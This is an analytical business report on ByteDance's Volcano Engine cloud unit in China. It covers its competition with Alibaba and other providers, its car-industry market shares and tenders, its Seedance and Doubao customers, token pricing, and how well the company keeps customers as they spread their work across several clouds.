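In these accounts, all the providers were competing with one another, and ByteDance was only one source of pressure. Zhipu and DeepSeek drew customers away from the cloud providers' own models, and some customers left the cloud providers altogether for Codex. But ByteDance had prioritized model services before most of its competitors, and its success gave them a reason to set ambitious targets of their own.

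According to a report published in August 2026, a leading Chinese cloud provider was running an internal "fire-fighting" campaign against Volcano Engine. The name is presumably a pun, since Volcano Engine's Chinese name begins with *huoshan*, the word for volcano, which literally means "fire mountain". If the report is accurate, this is the most direct response to ByteDance by any competitor.

The account doesn't name the provider. Alibaba is an obvious guess because it leads the market and has the most to lose, but "leading" could also describe Tencent, Huawei, Baidu or even the state-owned China Telecom. China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud ranked second in China for public cloud infrastructure in the second half of 2025, with 12.1% of the market. Alibaba also reportedly discounted less than Volcano Engine that month, which is some evidence against the guess, though a company can campaign against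 a competitor without cutting its prices.

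## Why do customers choose Volcano Engine, and do they stay?

Customers choose Volcano Engine mostly for its models, especially Seedance, and sometimes because it is cheaper. Many, particularly in the car industry, also use other clouds. Its largest customers seem to stay, but the figures the company cites as proof would look much the same if some of them had moved most of their work elsewhere.

According to 证券时报, companies surveyed by IDC said that the quality of a model's answers, performance, and security and compliance matter most when they choose AI cloud infrastructure. The absence of price is surprising in a market known for price wars. One explanation is that the large providers' prices had become similar, which left buyers less reason to choose on price. People may also prefer to tell a researcher that they care about quality. The newspaper gives no sample size or percentages, and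 the survey isn't specifically about Volcano Engine's customers. Companies' actual purchases are better evidence, and the car industry offers the most detail.

### Training cars and talking to drivers

A carmaker buys two different things from an AI cloud provider. It rents GPUs and storage to train driver-assistance software on video from its cars. It also buys the software and models for the AI assistant that answers the driver's questions and opens the windows.

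Alibaba leads in infrastructure for carmakers and Volcano Engine leads in assistants, according to IDC figures for the first half of 2026 that 象先志 reports:

| Market, first half of 2026 | Total revenue | Alibaba | Volcano Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud infrastructure for the car industry | 8.34 billion yuan | 45.1% (3.76 billion) | More than 14.9% (more than 1.24 billion) |
| In-car AI assistants | 0.71 billion yuan | Less than 45% (less than 0.32 billion) | 45% (0.32 billion) |

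象先志 gives only Volcano Engine and Alibaba's combined infrastructure share, which was more than 60%, so the figure for Volcano Engine's own share is a minimum. If the combined share was less than 70%, Volcano Engine's infrastructure revenue was between 1.24 billion and 2.1 billion yuan. That is at least 3.9 times its revenue from assistants, even though it ranked second in infrastructure and first in assistants.

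Volcano Engine has risen quickly in the infrastructure market. In the first half of 2024, the five leading suppliers were Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Together they had 92.3% of the market, so Volcano Engine had at most 7.7%. It entered the top five in the second half of that year, when AWS dropped out, and by the first half of 2026 it had passed Huawei, Tencent and Baidu.

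Alibaba's share also rose, from 35.7% in the second half of 2024 to 42% a year later, when the market was worth 6.8 billion yuan (Internet Info Agency, 2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue from the market was 111% higher than a year earlier, while the market grew by 88.1%. That is about 2 billion yuan of extra revenue, which may be as much as Volcano Engine's entire revenue from the market. So in the car industry, Volcano Engine has taken share from Alibaba's smaller rivals, not from Alibaba. Some of the growth also came from higher prices, since AI chips cost more to rent and fast storage cost 20% to 30% more than a year earlier.

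Li Auto, a Chinese maker of hybrid and electric cars, shows how a new cloud provider can win work from a customer that doesn't have to move its existing systems. Li Auto had mainly used Baidu's cloud, with a little from AWS, until it invited bids for a new computing project in 2022. It chose Volcano Engine to supply the computing power of more than 300 Nvidia servers, and Leiphone's account, which 象先志 cites, lists a lower price among the reasons. By July 2024, Li Auto was still working with Baidu, as well as with Volcano Engine and Alibaba.

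### The assistant in the dashboard

IDC expects the market for in-car assistants to reach 1.66 billion yuan in 2026 and 4.71 billion by 2030, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). These figures cover software, model services, applications and their upkeep, but not screens or chips. Even the 2030 forecast is little more than half of what the car industry spent on public cloud infrastructure in the first six months of 2026.

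Volcano Engine says that Doubao runs in more than 7 million cars, across 50 brands and 145 models, and handles over 30 million requests and transactions a day, or about four per car. Its 320 million yuan of revenue for the half-year works out to about 46 yuan per car. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the 7 million count dates from October and fewer cars would have had Doubao in the spring.

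The best-known customer is Tesla's Chinese business, which began adding Doubao services to the Model 3 and Model Y through a software update in late July 2026. Mercedes-Benz also chose Volcano Engine for its cars in mainland China, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mercedes-Benz partners with ByteDance’s cloud service platform to enhance in-vehicle digital experience*. Foreign carmakers have a practical reason to want a Chinese model, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. That doesn't explain why they would choose Doubao over Qwen, and BMW plans to build the AI system for its next generation of cars on Alibaba's models instead.

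Doubao's popularity as a chatbot may help Volcano Engine attract carmakers. Many drivers already use Doubao on their phones, so a carmaker can advertise an assistant they know. SAIC's Roewe brand made that familiarity part of its pitch for the Jiayue 07, the first car with the complete Doubao Cockpit Assistant, and reported more than 40,000 pre-orders. Price, design and range must account for many of those orders, so the number is weak evidence of the assistant's appeal.

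### Voyah's two tenders

Voyah is an electric-car brand of the state-owned group Dongfeng. In March 2026 it published the result of a tender for public cloud services for the data its cars produce. Alibaba came first with a bid of about 11.9 million yuan, followed by Tencent and Huawei. Volcano Engine also bid but finished outside the top three.

象先志 doesn't report the other companies' prices or how Voyah weighted price against quality, so Volcano Engine may have lost on either. A shorter track record may have counted against it, because storing and processing vehicle data is closer to ordinary cloud computing than to selling models. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are China's three largest suppliers of ordinary cloud services and could point to longer experience with similar systems.

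That explanation would be more convincing if Volcano Engine had won Voyah's next contract, which was for AI computing. On 4 August Voyah invited proposals for a pool of computing power to develop large models and self-driving software, according to 云头条's *岚图汽车 1620 万、算力大单* (2026). It asked for good value, reliability, compliance with security and legal requirements, and room to grow. Tencent won 16.2 million yuan of the work, out of a total of about 82.5 million. The other suppliers that 象先志 names are the Hubei branches of China's three state-owned telecom operators, which therefore shared about 66 million, more than five times Alibaba's bid in March.

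象先志 doesn't say whether Alibaba or Volcano Engine bid for the second project. Voyah is only one buyer, and as a state-owned company based in Hubei, it may be unusually comfortable with the local branches of state-owned operators. Still, the two tenders show that winning one contract doesn't guarantee more work from the same customer. Alibaba came first in March, and within six months Voyah gave a much larger contract to other suppliers.

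Voyah's requirements also only partly match IDC's survey. Both include security and compliance, but Voyah also asked for value for money. That makes sense for renting GPUs, because a carmaker brings its own software and an Nvidia chip does the same calculations in any data centre. The quality of Doubao's answers hardly matters to a carmaker training a driving system, though it does matter to one choosing a car's assistant.

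### Film studios, programmers and laboratories

Producers of short dramas, which viewers watch on their phones in episodes of a minute or two, came to Volcano Engine for Seedance. In early 2026, some customers were offering to pay millions of yuan in advance for access. The low cost of generating a drama explains their enthusiasm. At the price of Seedance 2.0 Mini, about 0.5 yuan a second, generating every scene once for a drama of 60 episodes of 90 seconds each would cost 2,700 yuan. If the producer discarded nine takes out of ten, the cost would still be only 27,000 yuan. A better model that needed fewer takes could easily be worth a higher price per second.

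Legal safety mattered as well as picture quality, because an advertising agency can't use a clip that gets its client sued. Tan Dai told Cheng that Volcano Engine waited at least two months after Seedance 2.0 became popular before selling it to companies through an API (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model). He said the company spent that time mainly on copyright protection. Tan also said that agencies belonging to WPP, the British advertising group, work with Volcano Engine in many countries, and that markets outside China bring in almost half of Seedance's business. In this case, a buyer's concern for compliance could favour a large supplier over a small one.

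Programmers have been much less attached to ByteDance. Many asked cloud salespeople for Zhipu's GLM by name and were willing to pay for it. 36Kr's interviewer told Tan that Zhipu had raised GLM's price three times because it couldn't meet demand. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu had 10.6% of China's revenue from language-model services, slightly more than Volcano Engine's 10.2%, 华尔街见闻 reports. Zhipu did this as an independent developer competing with a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

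Volcano Engine also sells GLM, but programmers who buy it there have no particular reason to stay, because its rivals sell it as well. ByteDance tried to give them a reason with Doubao 2.1 Pro.

University laboratories choose mainly on price. A laboratory with a fixed grant can run more experiments if tokens cost less, and it can often repeat a failed run the next day, whereas a retailer's chatbot has to work while customers are waiting. If a laboratory used a model to sort 10 billion tokens of scientific papers by subject, the input would cost 60,000 yuan with Doubao 2.1 Pro and about 8,000 with Doubao Lite. If a rival cloud offered a suitable model for 5,000, the laboratory would lose little by switching. Price isn't the only factor, however. Xi'an Jiaotong University's agent platform offers Doubao, but its course recommended GLM and Qwen for analysing battery data.

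### Do the largest customers stay?

Volcano Engine's main evidence of loyalty is the number of companies that have each used more than a trillion tokens in total. That number rose from 100 in December 2025 to 200 in June 2026. Tan said that "basically none" of the original 100 had left.

The count can't show whether customers stay, because a cumulative total never falls. A company that used its trillionth token in November 2025 and switched to Qwen the next day would still be among the 200. A company could even join the list after cutting its use sharply. If it had used 950 billion tokens by December and only 10 billion a month after that, it would reach a trillion in May.

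A trillion tokens also sounds like more money than it is. At Doubao Pro's 2024 price of 0.0008 yuan per thousand, it costs 800,000 yuan. A company that had spread this over two years would have paid about 33,000 yuan a month. The cost depends greatly on what the customer bought:

| Product | Price per million tokens | Cost of a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Pro, 2024, input | 0.8 yuan | 0.8 million yuan |
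| Doubao 2.1 Pro, input | 6 yuan | 6 million yuan |
| Seedance 2.0 Mini | 23 yuan | 23 million yuan |

The 200 companies could therefore include a film studio that pays Volcano Engine tens of millions of yuan and an online shop that has paid less than a million since 2024.

Market growth alone would also have produced roughly this doubling. If Volcano Engine had roughly half of the tokens in IDC's counts, its outside customers' cumulative use grew from about 1,000 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to about 2,450 trillion at the end of June 2026, a 2.4-fold increase in six months. With that much growth, many companies would have passed a trillion even if Volcano Engine had been no better than its rivals at keeping customers.

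Tan's remark that almost nobody left is more useful because it concerns the same 100 companies over time. It is also plausible, since six months is short, companies were using more AI everywhere, and closing an account takes more effort than using it less. But Tan did not define leaving, so a customer that moved 90% of its work to another cloud and kept Volcano Engine for the rest might still count as having stayed.

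Volcano Engine has not published its revenue retention, which software companies usually report to show how much last year's customers spend this year. If customers who paid 100 million yuan last year pay 130 million this year, retention is 130%, even if a few of them have left. Volcano Engine says it has more than a million business and individual users, but that number includes both carmakers and people who signed up to try a programming tool.

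IDC's revenue estimates are less flattering to Volcano Engine's text business. Volcano Engine earned roughly 1.2 billion yuan from models of all kinds in 2025, an average of 0.6 billion per half-year, and about 0.5 billion from language models in the first half of 2026. In those six months, Chinese companies spent 5 billion yuan on language models, compared with 3.07 billion on models of every kind in all of 2025. The comparison is rough, because IDC has revised some of its figures and the 2025 total includes some video and images, but it suggests that most of the new spending on language models went to other suppliers. Existing customers may have kept their existing work on Volcano Engine and bought their newer, more expensive tokens elsewhere.

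### When is it hard to leave?

Tan accepts that simple uses of a model create little loyalty. His example was a company that uses a model only to help its programmers write code faster, without connecting it closely to its production systems. Leaving is much harder if the model becomes part of the company's security system or another essential system. Tan compared this with the early cloud business, when providers sold little except servers and customers could switch easily. Customers became more dependent as they adopted databases and other products that worked together.

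Tan's rule for pricing helps estimate the difference. He thinks a customer will move only if it gains at least two or three times what the move costs. Suppose another provider offers the furniture retailer an equally good model for 30% less than Doubao 2.1 Pro. If the retailer only has a chatbot that answers questions, connecting and testing the new model might take a programmer a day and cost 2,000 yuan. A million answers cost 27,000 yuan with Doubao, so the retailer would save 8,100 yuan on them by moving. It would meet Tan's threshold after 500,000 to 740,000 answers, which a busy website could reach in months.

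The retailer would have less reason to move its refund agent. It would have to rebuild the agent's workflows and plug-ins and test them on old cases, which might cost 30,000 yuan. Each refund uses about 0.23 yuan of tokens, so a 30% discount saves less than 0.07 yuan. The retailer would need to process about 435,000 refunds to recover the cost of moving, more than a furniture shop is likely to have. A competitor could hardly win this customer with cheaper tokens and would need a model that made noticeably fewer mistakes.

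Film producers are among Volcano Engine's best customers, but they have little to move if they switch providers. A finished drama no longer needs Seedance, so a producer can make the next one with Alibaba's HappyHorse and lose only some experience in writing prompts for Seedance. This may be one reason Volcano Engine wants to build more software around the model. A studio that kept its characters, sets and unfinished scenes in a Volcano Engine product would have much more to transfer.

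Carmakers training driving systems depend on engineering work done with their suppliers. A vice-president of the driver-assistance developer Haomo said that training slowed when its data changed from single pictures to video clips, because GPUs sat idle waiting for data. Haomo wrote its own file system, and Volcano Engine helped improve the computing, the communication between machines and the training software. A carmaker that moves to a cheaper cloud may have to repeat such work, and if its GPUs are then idle a third of the time, a 30% discount would not lower its training costs.

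Alibaba benefits from the same kind of tie. It worked with the electric-car maker XPeng on a computing centre that opened in 2022, and by August 2026 XPeng was also using T-Head's Zhenwu chips. Software adapted to those chips will run less well on other suppliers' chips until engineers adapt it again.

How hard it is for a carmaker to switch in-car assistants depends on which product it buys. The Doubao Cockpit Assistant is a single system that reads hundreds of signals from the car and controls navigation, entertainment and other functions. In the Roewe it connects to more than 2,000 functions, which a new supplier would have to connect and test again. Volcano Engine also sells a kit of separate parts. The kit takes more work at the start, but Gasgoo points out that it leaves the carmaker in control of the product, and the carmaker could presumably replace one part at a time. Software updates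 reduce the risk of lock-in with either product. Tesla used one to add Doubao to cars it had already sold, and could in principle replace Doubao the same way.

In September, ByteDance's chief executive described a plan to tie agents, models and workplace software more closely together. Yicai Global's account of the speech suggests that this should make customers more dependent on ByteDance. An employee's agent that relies on years of Feishu messages is harder to move to another provider than a model that answers isolated questions.

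Customers who depend on a supplier also risk having it withdraw the product. Seyfferth (2026), in *ByteDance beendet die Firmentarife von Coze, der Datenexport ist noch ungeklärt*, reported in early November that ByteDance would stop selling business plans for its agent-building tool Coze on 30 November and end them in late 2027, and that it was still unclear how customers could export their agents. Customers have about a year to move, which is reasonable notice, and ByteDance has published the core of Coze for anyone to run. But a company with dozens of agents must now rebuild or transfer them on ByteDance's timetable, and some companies will surely compare other suppliers first.

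### Several clouds at once

Chinese companies seem to use more than one cloud as a norm. IDC surveyed 120 such companies that operate abroad and concluded that using several clouds was the default. At first, these companies mostly looked for the cheapest servers. They now want wide geographical coverage, good networks, help with local law and protection against failures. Few providers are equally good at all of these everywhere.

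Carmakers also use several clouds to keep down the cost of their main systems, according to ResearchAndMarkets' *Automotive Cloud Service Platform Research Report 2026* (2026). Alibaba's publicity also suggests that they use more than one. 东方财富网's *IDC最新报告：阿里云占中国汽车公共云市场份额超45%* (2026) reports that every Chinese carmaker uses Alibaba Cloud. If so, every Chinese carmaker that uses Volcano Engine also uses its largest competitor.

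Three carmakers that were early customers of Volcano Engine have also used its rivals' products. By 2026 more than a thousand of Geely's developers were using Qoder, Alibaba's programming tool, and Changan had introduced Alibaba's QwenWork in research, manufacturing and sales. NIO has stored driver-assistance data with Tencent. This doesn't mean that they left Volcano Engine. A large carmaker has enough separate projects for several suppliers, and having a second supplier helps it negotiate with the first.

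Companies want only a limited number of cloud suppliers because their engineers have to learn each cloud's tools and move data between them. IDC noted in 2024 that carmakers were reducing their clouds to two or three. This probably helped Volcano Engine once it was among those chosen, and it may explain why Huawei, Tencent and Baidu lost share while both leaders gained. It also makes Volcano Engine's position safer than it would seem from how easily customers can buy tokens elsewhere, as long as it remains one of the two or three.

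Companies may also worry about trusting ByteDance with their data, but neither Voyah's tender nor the other carmakers' choices provide evidence that a customer rejected Volcano Engine because ByteDance owns it. Security and compliance ranked high in IDC's survey, and Voyah required both, but customers have these concerns about any cloud. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz, which have a lot to lose from a data leak, put Volcano Engine's software in their cars.

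Some companies have a reason to hesitate. An online shop competes with Douyin, which also sells goods, and may not want to keep its sales records on ByteDance's machines. But the shop also competes with Alibaba's Taobao, so this concern gives it little reason to choose Alibaba instead. JD.com, one of Alibaba's main rivals in online retail, was among Volcano Engine's first customers in 2021. Companies that worry about both can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and the large amount of private computing power in China suggests that many do.
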